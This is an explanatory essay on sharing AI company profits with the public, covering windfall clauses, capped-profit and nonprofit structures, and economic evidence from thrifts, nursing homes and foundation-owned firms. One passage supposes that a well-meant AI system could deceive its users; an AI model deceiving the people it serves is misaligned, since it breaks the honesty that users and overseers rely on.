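# Sharing AI profits with users and the public as a credible commitment to alignment

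## What a promise to share AI profits is meant to guarantee

AI profit sharing is any arrangement that gives AI users, a country's citizens or the public at large part of what AI companies earn. The main proposals take four forms. Under a windfall clause, a company makes a binding promise to give away part of its profits if they become extremely large. A capped-profit structure limits investors' returns to a fixed multiple of their investment and passes the excess to a nonprofit. With a public shareholding, a government or a publicly owned fund holds shares in AI companies on citizens' behalf. A data dividend pays people for the use of data they produced.

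*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) lists several aims for sharing AI profits. Those concerned with distribution include easing the burden on people who lose their jobs to automation, keeping the gap between leading and lagging countries from widening, and paying for the human work and creativity that went into the training data. The paper also argues that a company can show it means to develop AI for the common good by agreeing to share its profits. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), the report that introduced the proposal of that name, makes the same argument. This claim about how the company will behave needs its own evidence, because a company can pay out a great deal of money without changing any decision about its products.

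Sharing AI profits is a current issue in late 2026 because large profits are expected but have mostly not arrived. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, sold shares to the public in November and was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Yet the company was still unprofitable under standard accounting rules, according to Ortutay's *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Its investors were paying for future profits, the same profits that a promise to share would cover. Politicians in Washington are debating public stakes in AI companies and taxes on their profits, and economists have begun to compare the options. Korinek and Lockwood's *Public Finance in the Age of AI* assesses windfall clauses and sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds)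 alongside taxes on robots and computing power.

### AI rents

A company can share only part of its profit, because investors and skilled staff will leave if they can earn more elsewhere. AI rents are the profits from AI above what it takes to keep them. If a company makes $25 billion in a year, and its investors and staff would have stayed for $10 billion of that, the other $15 billion is rent. In principle, that money could go to others without driving anyone away.

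In practice the line is hard to draw, because investors put in most of the capital before anyone knew which companies would succeed. An investor who expects one bet in ten to pay off needs that one to return ten times the stake just to break even. Some of what looks like rent after a success is therefore the reward that persuaded investors to take the risk, and a rule that took all the apparent rent would discourage future investment.

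Economists do not all use "rents" this way. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) uses "AI rents" for the capital income from AI that the public could capture, and adds the profit from market power separately. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) comes closer to the narrow sense. It distinguishes between the lasting income from owning AI intellectual property and the ordinary return on capital, which competition drives to zero once the economy has automated. The narrow sense is more useful for judging a promise because it shows how much a company could give up and still keep operating.

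Rents also depend on competition. Where rivals can offer an equally good system, prices fall, users gain directly, and little profit is left to share. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* treats this as a real alternative to taxing the rent, with the drawback that it leaves the state nothing to tax. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) finds, in a model, that all workers do better under competition than under monopoly, so long as the state redistributes. The larger output more than covers the larger transfers that competition requires. The model does not settle whether monopoly might speed up the development of AI. Still, users who receive a share of a monopolist's profit are partly getting back what they were overcharged.

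### Developer alignment and model alignment

"Alignment" has two senses that are easy to confuse in discussions of profit sharing. Model alignment is how far an AI system does what its makers and users intend, without harmful aims of its own. Developer alignment is how far a company's decisions serve its users and the public. A well-meaning company may build a system that deceives its users, because nobody yet knows how to train deception out reliably. An obedient system may also serve a company that overcharges its customers or sells their secrets.

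Profit sharing adds nothing to a model's training, so it can improve alignment only by changing how much care the developer takes through longer testing before release, more spending on safety research, or a decision to hold back a product that fails its tests. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) starts from this link between profit sharing and care. It builds on models of competition in which companies face strong pressure to deploy powerful systems before they are safe, and it treats a prior agreement to give away the largest profits as a possible remedy. According to the paper, the remedy depends on companies having a reason to join and believing one another's commitments.

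### Why a promise about future profits is hard to believe

A promise can be hard to believe because of what economists call time inconsistency. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott set out the problem in 1977, and the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2004) on their work gives an example. A government pledges a tax cut to companies that invest. Once they have invested, they cannot easily take the investment back, so the government does better by withdrawing the cut and collecting the revenue. Companies that foresee this will not invest, so the pledge fails, even though the government would have gained from being able to bind itself to it. The problem can arise even if the government is sincere and shares its citizens' aims, because the plan that was best beforehand is no longer best once the companies have invested.

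An AI company has good reasons to promise to share its profits now, but may have less reason to keep that promise once the profits arrive. Today it needs customers who trust it, researchers who could work elsewhere, and governments that let it build and sell. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that signing such a commitment could bring goodwill, make recruitment easier and lower the risk of hostile regulation or expropriation. They cite one study in which companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid wages 38% lower than companies with a poor one. Other differences between the companies may explain part of that gap, but it suggests that the reward for looking responsible can be large and can come early. The company has to pay out only later, when it is rich, its customers have built their businesses around its products, and its own systems may do much of the work for which it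 once had to recruit.

Let P be the company's yearly profit when payment falls due, s the share it has promised, and L what it would lose by refusing to pay. If the company acts only in its own interest, it will pay only if s × P is no greater than L. Success raises s × P, and it also lowers L if it frees the company from its dependence on staff, customers and governments. The promise is therefore weakest when the public would most want to collect. A credible commitment is a promise that the promiser will still have reason to keep, or that others can force it to keep, when breaking it would otherwise be in the promiser's interest. To make one, the company has to raise L in advance or give up the power to refuse.

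In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) gave the classic explanation of why someone would choose to limit their own options. Textbooks list the right to be sued among a corporation's legal privileges. It is a privilege because a company that nobody could sue could not borrow or sign a contract, since nobody would rely on its word. In Schelling's starkest case, a kidnapper would like to release his prisoner, and the prisoner would gladly swear never to inform on him, but the prisoner stays captive because they can find no way to make the oath binding. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2005) on Schelling's work uses the comparison of burning one's bridges for his general point that worsening one's own options can be to one's advantage.

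Schelling remarks in a footnote that people in an earlier age exchanged hostages. Oliver Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, applied the idea to ordinary business. He argued that such commitments appear mainly where someone has to make an irreversible and specialised investment. For example, a supplier who must build machinery useful to only one buyer will hesitate, because the buyer may cancel once it is built. The supplier can go ahead if the buyer first hands over something valuable that it would forfeit by cancelling. This pledge makes cancelling less attractive and partly compensates the supplier if the buyer cancels anyway. It may also suggest that the buyer intends to go through with the deal, since a buyer who planned to cancel would be reluctant to offer it.

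Like the supplier, several groups that deal with an AI company commit themselves first. Researchers give it their best years, customers rebuild their operations around its products, and governments grant permissions they cannot in practice take back. A bare announcement that the company will share its profits gives them no security. Shares already held by an independent trustee would be closer to a hostage, provided that the company could not recover them.

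Schelling adds that often nobody can observe the conduct a bargain is about, so the parties write the bargain in terms of something they can observe. An employer who cannot measure a salesman's skill and effort, for example, pays a commission on sales. Profit is at least roughly measurable, while a company's regard for the public is not, so money is a natural thing to base a contract on. But a company could keep such a contract to the letter and still neglect its purpose.

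### Signals, incentives and control

Sharing profits could make a developer serve the public better in three ways. It could reveal the company's existing intentions, change what is profitable for the company, or let other people make some of its decisions.

A costly signal is an act that reveals good intentions because it would cost too much for someone without them. The benefit of sending it must exceed the cost to a sincere company but not the cost to an insincere one. If it costs both of them little, both will send it and outsiders will learn nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues call signing a windfall clause a "convincing, costly signal" of ethical intent. But in answering the objection that directors may not give away shareholders' money, they argue that the clause costs little in expectation, because windfall profits are so unlikely, and brings significant benefits. That argument weakens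 the first, because a cynical company could accept it and sign too. The signal is stronger if the company itself thinks enormous profits are likely, but not if it expects to find a way out of paying, so how much signing reveals depends on how well the clause can be enforced.

Changing the company's incentives looks more promising, but an ordinary gift of money does not change them. Suppose a company chooses its prices and level of care, together called a, to maximise its profit P(a). If it gives away a fixed fraction s of that profit, it keeps (1 − s) × P(a), which is largest at the same choice of a, just as half of the biggest profit is more than half of any smaller one. The company therefore charges the same prices, runs the same tests and releases its products on the same day as it would have without the gift.

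The result changes if the people in charge also care about something besides the profit they keep. If they value it at V(a), they maximise (1 − s) × P(a) + V(a), so V matters more the more profit they have promised away. Sharing profits then makes the company treat users better if V stands for their welfare, but makes it more reckless if V stands for prestige or the ambition to build the most powerful system first. A payment that varied with conduct, such as one that rose after the company had caused harm, would change the calculation more directly, though somebody would have to observe the conduct.

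Sharing profits also gives the recipients incentives. A residual claim, usually held by shareholders, is the right to whatever profit remains after a company has met all its other obligations. If the public holds such a claim, it gains when the company earns more, even when the extra profit comes from overcharging users, so citizens' interests as owners may conflict with their interests as customers.

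Control rights are the power to appoint directors and decide what a company does. Common shares usually combine them with a residual claim on the company's profits, which is perhaps why people assume that a share of the profits brings a say. But a company can issue shares that earn dividends and carry no vote, and it can let an outside body appoint directors without paying that body anything. Seger and colleagues make the same distinction between "democratising" AI profits and democratising AI governance, which means bringing democratic processes into decisions about how companies develop and release AI. They give governance the principal role because that is where people settle the trade-offs between access, profit and risk. Citizens who receive a dividend but have no vote cannot delay a release that worries them, and even citizens who can vote may not delay it if they mainly want the dividend.

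### Four questions to ask of any arrangement

Windfall clauses, profit caps, public shareholdings and data dividends differ in legal form and scale, but asking the same four questions about each one shows what it commits a developer to do.

1. What triggers payment? A threshold may be so high that no company ever reaches it, and reported profit may miss the rent altogether. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, which has Britain in view, the ordinary corporate tax collects almost nothing, because the rent leaves the country as a tax-deductible licence fee. A contract that counted only the profits of a local subsidiary would have the same hole.

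2. Who receives the money? Users, the citizens of one country, the world's poor and the people whose writing trained a model are different groups with different claims. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that taxes mainly benefit citizens of the state that levies them, whereas AI may cost people their jobs in countries that tax no AI company at all.

3. Who can enforce the promise? Somebody needs both the legal standing to sue and a reason to do so. As Schelling notes, a promise is a commitment to the other party in the bargain, and that party can release the promiser from it. A charity that owes its existence to the company, or a government that wants the company's goodwill, might do so for a good deal less than the sum due.

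4. Which decision changes? The answer should name one: a price, a release date, the size of a testing budget, the choice of a director. If nobody can name a decision that would have gone differently, the arrangement is a transfer of money. It may still be well worth having for the people it reaches, but it gives users no added protection against the company that pays.

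## When giving up profit changes how a company treats its users

If a company cares only about money, giving away a fixed fraction of its profit, whether 5% or 95%, does not change how it treats its users, because the most profitable choice stays the same. Economists call such a levy neutral. It also does not matter who receives the money, unless users get it as a discount on each purchase, which amounts to a lower price.

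Giving up profit changes a company's decisions when the people in charge also care about something besides money, and the size of the change depends on what else they care about.

### A worked example

Suppose a company can take less care over a product, for example by shortening its testing, employing fewer people to investigate complaints, or quietly serving a cheaper model. Cutting care by an amount x earns an extra 10x million dollars. The owner, who makes the decision, also suffers from a bad conscience, lost standing among colleagues, or the anger of the staff. This harm doesn't appear in the accounts, but it is as bad for the owner as losing 5x² million dollars. Because it grows with the square of x, a small cut troubles the owner very little and each further cut troubles them more than the last.

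After giving away a share s of the profit, an owner who cuts care by x gets 10(1 − s)x − 5x². Cutting further brings in 10(1 − s) per unit and adds 10x per unit to the personal cost, so the owner stops where the two are equal, at x = 1 − s. An owner who keeps all the profit therefore cuts care by 1, while one who gives away half cuts it by 0.5, which halves the harm to users if harm is proportional to the cut.

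The gift works because it reduces the owner's reward for cutting care but not the personal cost. If the 5x² were instead profit lost because customers notice and leave, the owner would get (1 − s)(10x − 5x²). The gift would then reduce both terms equally, so the owner would cut care by 1 whatever share is given away. With neither cost, the owner would cut care as far as possible for any s below 100%.

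A different motive reverses the effect. Let x now be how far a company brings forward a release, and suppose that rushing reduces profit by 5x² through repairs, refunds and lawsuits. An owner who wanted only money would not rush at all, but this owner also values being first, or being powerful, at 2x. The owner bears only 5(1 − s)x² of the loss, and so chooses x = 0.2/(1 − s). Giving away half the profit doubles the rush, because the recipients then bear half the loss.

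| What the owner weighs | x if the owner keeps all profit | x if the owner gives away 50% | x if the owner gives away 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit from cutting care against conscience, standing or staff anger | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Profit from cutting care against lost customers | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Being first against the profit lost by rushing | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Real arrangements can easily lose the benefit in the table's top row, because the owner may value the money given away. If each dollar in the recipients' hands is worth w to the owner, an owner who gives away a share s of the profit cuts care by 1 − s(1 − w). A founder who pledges half the profit to a cause they value as highly as their own wealth (w = 1) therefore cuts care by 1, as much as an owner who keeps all the profit.

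The gift must also grow with profit. A flat donation of $20 million a year doesn't reduce how much the company keeps of each extra dollar it earns, so it doesn't change x. Whoever makes the decision must personally lose money from the gift. If a board pledges half the profit but doubles the chief executive's shareholding to compensate, the chief executive has the same incentive as before.

Finally, the personal cost may shrink, perhaps because the employees who used to object have left. If it falls to 2.5x², the owner cuts care by 2(1 − s), and giving away half the profit only returns the harm to its original level.

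### Buyers who cannot judge what they get

The legal scholar Henry Hansmann explained in 1980 why buyers might care who keeps a seller's profit. When buyers cannot easily evaluate a service or bargain over it, a seller who wants to get rich can give them less than they paid for. For example, a patient who arrives at a hospital in an emergency cannot shop around, and parents may struggle to tell how well a college teaches. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (Hwang and Lund, 2025) describes Hansmann's theory, called contract failure, as the leading economic account of why nonprofit businesses exist.

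A nonprofit may earn a surplus but may not pay it to the people who control it, a rule known as the nondistribution constraint. The manager of a nonprofit nursing home cannot keep the money saved by spending less on nurses, and so has less reason to cut that spending. Families who understand this may prefer the nonprofit even if they cannot check the quality of care.

Ellman's *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* (1982) objected that the theory suits donors and not customers. Donors who pay for food parcels abroad never see whether they arrive, but customers who buy lunch know whether they got it. Hwang and Lund raise a different difficulty, which is that nonprofits also own or run breweries, furniture makers and clothing companies, whose customers can judge the goods for themselves.

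Their explanation is that a purpose people believe in can partly replace the pressure from shareholders that usually keeps managers honest. It motivates employees and gives outsiders a standard to hold the organisation to, and people believe in it partly because the organisation visibly gives up profit for it. If they are right, giving up profit reduces the reward for cutting care and also makes cuts more unpleasant for whoever makes them, because it fills the company with people who would be angry about them.

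### Glaeser and Shleifer's model

*Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) turns Hansmann's idea into a model in which even a selfish founder may choose to run a nonprofit. The founder picks the legal form, sells one unit of a product, collects payment, and only then decides how good the product will be. Buyers cannot prove poor quality in court, so no contract can guarantee good quality.

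Buyers foresee that quality may fall short of the ideal, so they pay P = z − m(Q − q), where Q is the ideal quality, q is the quality they expect, z is what they would pay for the ideal, and m is the amount they deduct for each unit of shortfall. Making a product of quality q costs c(q), and each improvement costs more than the one before. Whatever the legal form, the founder suffers a non-cash loss of b for each unit of shortfall, out of altruism or concern for reputation. The founder of an ordinary company takes the profit as cash, but the founder of a nonprofit has to spend it on perks, such as better offices and longer holidays, and values each dollar of these at d, which is less than a dollar.

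The founder chooses the product's quality after being paid. In an ordinary company, the founder improves the product until the cost of a little more quality, c′(q), equals b. In a nonprofit, money spent on improvements would otherwise go to perquisites, which the founder values at only d per dollar, where d is below 1. The founder therefore keeps improving the product until d × c′(q) equals b, which happens at a higher quality. Buyers expect this and pay the nonprofit more.

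In an invented example of this trade-off, the ideal quality is 2. Buyers pay 10 for a product of that quality and 5 less for each unit of shortfall. A product of quality q costs q² to make. The founder bears a non-cash cost of 2 per unit of shortfall and values perquisites at half their cost.

- **Ordinary company:** the founder delivers quality 1. Buyers pay 5, production costs 1, and the founder takes 4 in cash, less 2 for the discomfort of falling short. The founder ends up with 2.
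- **Nonprofit:** the founder delivers quality 2. Buyers pay 10, production costs 4, and the surplus of 6 buys perquisites worth 3 to the founder, who has no shortfall to regret. The founder ends up with 3.

So the founder chooses the nonprofit, purely out of self-interest. Writing N for the quality a nonprofit delivers and F for the quality an ordinary company delivers, the general condition is

(b + m)(N − F) − [c(N) − c(F)] > (1 − d)[z − m(Q − N) − c(N)].

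The left side is what the founder of an ordinary company would gain from being able to guarantee the nonprofit's quality. The right side is what the founder loses by taking the surplus as perquisites instead of cash.

Different numbers can change the founder's choice. If buyers deduct only 3 per unit of shortfall, the ordinary company is worth 4 to the founder and the nonprofit is still worth 3, so the founder keeps the profit. The founder also keeps the profit if buyers still deduct 5 but will pay 14 for the ideal product. The ordinary company is then worth 6 and the nonprofit 5, because so much of the nonprofit's money would go on perquisites that the founder does not much want. Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that a very profitable firm is unlikely to be a nonprofit.

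A founder who cares more about quality will usually find the nonprofit form more attractive. The exception is a founder whose good character everyone already knows, since buyers would trust that person under any legal form. Glaeser and Shleifer suggest that buyers would have trusted Mother Teresa even if she had run a for-profit company.

If b is zero, neutrality returns, because neither founder has any reason to spend money on quality after collecting the price, and both deliver the worst product they can. The discount d has the same effect as the retained share 1 − s in the care-cutting example. An owner who must give away half of each dollar has the same incentive as a nonprofit manager who gets half as much pleasure from it. An ordinary company could therefore reassure its buyers by pledging profits instead of becoming a nonprofit, if it could not escape the pledge. Glaeser and Shleifer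 point out that nonprofit status also reassures nobody if the founder can collect the money, convert to an ordinary company and keep the surplus. American nonprofit hospitals have converted, though with restrictions on what the new company may do with the profits.

In the model, a general donation to an ordinary company has no effect on quality, because the owner values the next dollar as much as before. The same donation to a nonprofit can improve quality, because a manager who already has a good office gains little from a better one and may as well spend the money on the product.

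### Objections to the model

*Rethinking the contract-failure theory* (2026), an article in the *American Business Law Journal*, disputes the premise of this reasoning. It argues that it is a mistake to compare how much nonprofit and for-profit managers gain from cheating, because either will cheat if they gain anything at all. Both do gain, because poor work saves effort as well as money, so a nonprofit manager who may not keep the money still benefits by working less.

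How strong the objection is depends on two things in Glaeser and Shleifer's equations. The first is b, which represents how much a manager minds giving poor service. The article is right about managers who do not mind at all, but the model does not predict that the nonprofit form would improve them. The second is whether care takes mainly money or mainly effort. The nondistribution constraint reduces the value of saved cash but not of saved effort, so it should do more to protect a testing budget than to make managers read the test results attentively.

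A good reputation can make giving up profit unnecessary. *Quality, Reputation and the Choice of Organizational Form* (Vlassopoulos, 2009) extends Glaeser and Shleifer's model so that the founder deals with customers repeatedly, and finds that founders prefer for-profit status when they can sustain a reputation. *Relational Sanctions against Non-Profit Organizations* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2014) describes a related model in which customers can punish bad service with boycotts or reduced demand. If the punishment is strong enough, for-profit and non-profit firms in that model deliver the same expected quality.

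A commentary from the Society for Institutional and Organizational Economics (SIOE) describes the nonprofit form as a tradeoff in which weak incentives lead managers to try less hard both to exploit buyers and to keep costs down. The tradeoff is worthwhile only where exploitation would have done more harm than the higher costs.

### Savings institutions owned by depositors and by shareholders

American savings institutions, known as thrifts, allow an unusually good comparison between companies with and without shareholders. Some are stock companies, and others are mutuals, which have no shareholders and in principle belong to their depositors. Both kinds lend mainly for housing and operate under the same regulations. In a stock thrift, shareholders collect the gains from a risky loan, while depositors, or the fund that insures their deposits, bear much of the loss. A mutual has no separate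 shareholders who could gain by risking depositors' money.

Esty (1997), in *Organizational form and risk taking in the savings and loan industry*, found that profits varied more at stock thrifts than at mutuals between 1982 and 1988. Thrifts that converted from mutual to stock ownership also moved into riskier assets, and their profits became more variable. In *A case study of organizational form and risk shifting* (1997), he followed two thrifts that were similar before 1983. One adopted a riskier strategy only after it converted to stock ownership. It made significant payouts to its controlling shareholders before it failed.

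The pattern reappeared in the housing crash a generation later. *Organizational Form and Thrift Risk During the US Housing Boom and Bust* (Balla, Prescott and Rosenberger, 2025) examined 1,160 thrifts with assets under $10 billion. Between 2007 and 2013, 2.3% of the mutuals failed, compared with 11.5% of the stock thrifts. After controlling for each thrift's capital, earnings, types of loan and local economic conditions, the paper estimated that a thrift with average characteristics had about a 2.5% chance of failing, and that treating every mutual as a stock thrift raised that chance by 1.9 percentage points.

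That adjusted figure may be too low, because the adjustment removes some of the behaviour being studied. Loans for construction and land development were the only kind of lending that predicted failure, and stock thrifts made more of them during the boom. Among thrifts under the main federal supervisor, 55 stock thrifts and only three mutuals had more than a fifth of their assets in such loans. Sixteen of those stock thrifts failed. Across all of that supervisor's thrifts, the gap between mutuals and stock thrifts was not statistically significant after the adjustments.

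Depositors did little to make the mutuals cautious. Balla and colleagues note that depositors typically do not vote, or sign their votes over to the management, and that managers are hard to remove unless the thrift is close to failure. Managers can therefore run a mutual largely for their own benefit, and this makes them cautious because they own no shares that would gain value if a gamble paid off and would lose a comfortable job if it did not. The public got safer thrifts even though customers had no effective say. The drawbacks were some inefficiency and a shortage of capital, since a traditional mutual can grow only by retaining its earnings.

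Other studies complicate Esty's finding that thrifts became riskier after conversion. Jahera (2006) compared thrifts' finances before and after conversion and found no significant changes overall. Schrand and Unal (1998), in *Hedging and Coordinated Risk Management*, found that converting thrifts reduced their exposure to changes in interest rates. They explain this as a reallocation of risk, in which a firm that can bear only a limited amount reduces the risks that earn nothing and takes more of the profitable ones. If so, Esty's result still holds, but converted thrifts took more of the profitable risks rather than more of every kind.

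### Nursing homes

Nursing homes are a closer parallel to how a company treats its users. Residents may be too ill to complain, moving is hard, and relatives see only part of the care. Glaeser and Shleifer cite earlier evidence that for-profit homes used more sedatives, which are a cheap way to keep patients calm.

In 2009 Comondore and colleagues combined 82 studies comparing nonprofit and for-profit homes. They used random-effects models, according to *A Methodological Quality Evaluation of Meta-Analyses on Nursing Home Research*; these allow the true difference to vary from one study to another. *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care* gives the results, where a ratio of 1 would mean no difference:

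| Outcome | Nonprofit homes relative to for-profit homes | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| More or better-qualified staff | 1.11 | 1.07 to 1.14 |
| Pressure ulcers (bedsores) | 0.91 | 0.83 to 0.98 |
| Use of physical restraints | 0.93 | 0.82 to 1.05 |
| Failings found by government inspectors | 0.90 | 0.78 to 1.04 |

All four differences favour the nonprofits, but the last two could be due to chance. In 40 of the 82 studies, every statistically significant measure favoured nonprofit homes, and in three, every such measure favoured for-profit homes. The other 39 had mixed results or no significant ones. The average advantage is therefore real but modest, and a family choosing between two homes would learn only a little from their legal form.

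Price may account for part of the quality gap. *Trade-off Between Quality, Price, and Profit Orientation in Germany's Nursing Homes* (Geraedts, Harrington and colleagues, 2015) used the compulsory quality audits of all 10,168 German homes. The for-profit homes, 41% of the total, provided lower quality in five of six categories and charged about 10% less. Glaeser and Shleifer's model implies this combination, since buyers pay more where they expect better care. But an ordinary market in which some families knowingly choose a cheaper service would also produce it, and those families don't need a nonprofit's protection.

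Studies may also miss some of what nonprofits provide. Glaeser and Shleifer observe that researchers will probably have trouble measuring any kind of quality that nobody can specify in a contract or prove absent in court. For example, how kindly staff treat people in the middle of the night is harder to measure than the number of staff.

### Companies owned by foundations

Nonprofits own some large commercial companies, including Rolex and IKEA, and a foundation controls the Danish brewer Carlsberg. Hwang and Lund report that Denmark's roughly 1,400 foundations of this kind account for about half of the country's research and development. They also summarise a 2013 paper in which Steen Thomsen and Henry Hansmann found that foundation-owned companies perform as well as investor-owned ones, so a company can evidently prosper without shareholders who push for maximum profit.

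Profitability is not evidence of good treatment, however, and a foundation may want profit as much as any investor does. The Carlsberg Foundation spends its dividends on basic research in the sciences and humanities. The more it values that research, the more it has to gain from a profitable brewery, which is the case of w = 1 in the worked example. Funding research does not give the brewery a reason to make better beer. The Scott Trust, which owns the *Guardian*, exists to keep the newspaper's editorial interests free of commercial pressure. An owner whose purpose concerns the product itself has a reason to accept lower profits for the sake of readers.

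There is better evidence that nonprofit ownership makes an organisation last. Hwang and Lund cite a study by Lewellen, Phillips and Sertsios (2025), in which about 0.9% of for-profit American hospitals closed each year, compared with about 0.2% of nonprofit ones. People and businesses that depend on a service may value that stability, although an organisation can survive for a long time while serving them badly.

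Anthropic resembles these companies in that its founders gave control to a charitable trust with independent trustees, so Hwang and Lund count it as a nonprofit enterprise. But Anthropic also has ordinary shareholders, who may profit from its success. The trust changes who makes certain decisions without making each extra dollar less valuable to the investors and employees who hold shares. Hansmann's argument about sellers who cannot keep the surplus therefore does not apply to them.

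### Whether the form or the founder makes the difference

All these comparisons are hard to interpret because organisations choose their legal form. Careful people may found nonprofits and reckless people may convert mutuals, in which case the form reflects their character without changing it. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, the nonprofit form softens the incentives of anyone whose b is above zero, but the people with the highest b are also usually the most likely to choose it.

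Esty's before-and-after comparison deals with part of the problem by following the same thrift through its conversion, but it cannot show why the thrift converted when it did. Simons (1992) sets out the argument that conversion itself leads a thrift into more profitable but riskier projects, because it aligns managers' incentives more closely with those of stockholders. But managers who already wanted to take more risk may also have been readier to convert. Balla and colleagues also describe how many thrifts were insolvent in the 1980s, and how regulators encouraged conversion as a way to bring in new capital. A thrift that is close to failing has reasons to take more risk under either form of ownership.

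If careful founders choose to give up profit and careless ones do not, a customer can rely on nonprofit status as a sign of care, even if the status does not itself make founders careful. *Rethinking the contract-failure theory* doubts that the choice separates the two groups. An inefficient operator would have earned little profit anyway, so giving it up costs least for some of the operators buyers should avoid. Malani and David (2008), whom Hwang and Lund cite, examined whether nonprofits mention their status in their advertising, and argued from the results that the status is not a signal of quality.

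The source of the benefit matters when a promise has to last. If the benefit comes from the founders' character, it may end when they leave, but if it comes from the incentives, it will continue under successors who also care about something besides money. A government that forced every company to give up profit would get only the effect of the incentives, because the rule would apply to careless companies as well as careful ones.

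### Which conditions hold for AI products

Glaeser and Shleifer's argument applies wherever a seller can shortchange buyers after the sale, saves money by doing so, and also suffers from it in some non-financial way. AI products largely meet the first two conditions. People often ask an AI system about law or medicine because they do not know the answer, so it is hard for them to notice a bad one. They cannot see how long the company tested the system, and the company can replace it with a cheaper version after they have subscribed. The company saves money by cutting testing or computing power.

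The non-financial drawbacks are harder to establish. Many people who build AI systems say they care about safety, and researchers who object to a decision can resign. But the same people may badly want to be first. Giving up profit strengthens both motives relative to money, and outsiders cannot easily tell which is stronger in a particular company. Rivals' responses to one another complicate matters further.

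Reputation already protects users from problems they can easily notice. A programmer finds out within days whether a coding assistant works and can switch to another, so an ordinary profit-seeking company has enough reason to make it work well. Reputation protects users less from harms that are rare, slow or hard to trace, such as a subtle bias in advice or a failure that happens once in a million conversations. A weaker profit incentive could help in these cases.

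Some of the worst possible harms would fall on people who are not customers, such as the patients of a hospital that a criminal attacks with an AI system's help. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, a selfish founder gives up profit because doing so guarantees quality that buyers will pay more for. But buyers may pay very little extra to protect strangers. If so, m is close to zero for that kind of safety, and only altruism, donors or the law would lead a founder to give up profit for it. The thrifts are a more encouraging precedent, because the mutuals' caution protected a deposit insurer that was not their customer. Limits on investors' returns are an attempt to reproduce that caution in companies that still need investors.

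The need for investors is a serious obstacle to giving up profit. A mutual can grow on retained earnings, but Anthropic has relied on investors' money. Large AI rents would make giving up profit even harder. In the numerical example, the founder abandoned the nonprofit form once buyers would pay 14 instead of 10. A developer that gives up its profits while they are small will face the same temptation when they become large, and its users' protection will then depend on how hard the arrangement is to undo.

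## The windfall clause, a contract to give away extreme profits

O'Keefe and colleagues want companies to sign the windfall clause while extreme profits are still unlikely. The clause's value depends on how well it binds the companies if those profits arrive.

### The parties and the payment

The contract is between the AI company, called the signatory, and the distributor, the organisation that receives the money and spends it for the public's benefit. As a party to the contract, the distributor can sue if the company does not pay.

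O'Keefe and colleagues sketch three possible distributors. One is a fund whose expert managers give grants to whatever does most for human welfare. Another is a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary. The third would pay to apply AI to the United Nations' development goals, under an oversight body that might include AI companies. The distributor might also publicise the company's generosity. Giving the company something in return for its money helps to make the contract binding, but a distributor with that role may be slow to sue the company.

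The payment depends on the company's profit for the year, before income tax and including its subsidiaries, as a share of gross world product (GWP), the total yearly output of the world economy. An outside body such as the World Bank would supply the GWP figure. O'Keefe and colleagues offer an illustrative schedule that works like income tax brackets:

| Part of the year's profit | Share the company gives away |
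|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% of GWP | 0% |
| From 0.1% to 1% of GWP | 1% |
| From 1% to 10% of GWP | 20% |
| Above 10% of GWP | 50% |

A company whose profits equal 2% of GWP would owe nothing on the first 0.1% of GWP. It would owe 1% of the next 0.9%, which is 0.009% of GWP, and 20% of the last 1%, which is 0.2% of GWP. The total is 0.209% of GWP, or about a tenth of the company's profits.

The 1% bracket raises little money and roughly matches what a typical large American company already gives to charity. It is meant to get the company used to paying, let the distributor learn to spend while the sums are small, and provide evidence in court that the company meant the contract to bind it.

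### What the schedule would collect

In 2018 only Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, passed the first threshold. It made about $111 billion when GWP was $85.8 trillion, so it would have owed 1% of the $25 billion above the threshold, or about $250 million. Apple, the most profitable technology company that year, made $59.5 billion and would have owed nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history whose profits had reached 1% of GWP, the level at which they start to call profits a windfall.

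The thresholds rise with the world economy. With GWP at a round $120 trillion, the schedule gives these payments:

| Yearly profit | Share of GWP | Payment | Payment as a share of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120 billion | 0.1% | nothing | 0% |
| $150 billion | 0.125% | $0.3 billion | 0.2% |
| $600 billion | 0.5% | $4.8 billion | 0.8% |
| $1.2 trillion | 1% | $10.8 billion | 0.9% |
| $2.4 trillion | 2% | $251 billion | 10.5% |
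| $12 trillion | 10% | $2.2 trillion | 18.1% |

On these figures, a technology company would have to earn twice Apple's 2018 profit before it owed anything, and twenty times Apple's 2018 profit to reach the 20% rate. Anthropic would owe nothing, since it was still unprofitable under standard accounting rules when it sold shares to the public.

Under the schedule, the share of profits given away also depends heavily on how many companies earn them. If one company earned 4.5% of GWP, it would give away about 16% of its profits. If five companies earned 0.9% each, their total profit would be the same, but they would give away less than 1% of it. The clause therefore insures against a single company earning extreme profits, but it would redistribute little from an AI boom that made several companies very rich.

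The clause has only a tiny effect on the conduct of a company of any size that exists today. In the earlier example of an owner whose conscience limits cuts in care, giving away 1% of each extra dollar reduces the cut from 1 to 0.99. The cut shrinks by a fifth only once profits pass 1% of gross world product. A separate argument, based on models of races between developers, is that sharing the winnings makes rivals less hasty in pursuing them.

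### What signing costs

O'Keefe and colleagues use a deliberately simple case to estimate the cost of signing. A company earns $5 trillion in 2060, in 2010 dollars, when gross world product is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, $24 billion on the next $2.4 trillion and $464 billion on the rest, a total of $488 billion. They assume it owes the same sum every year afterwards.

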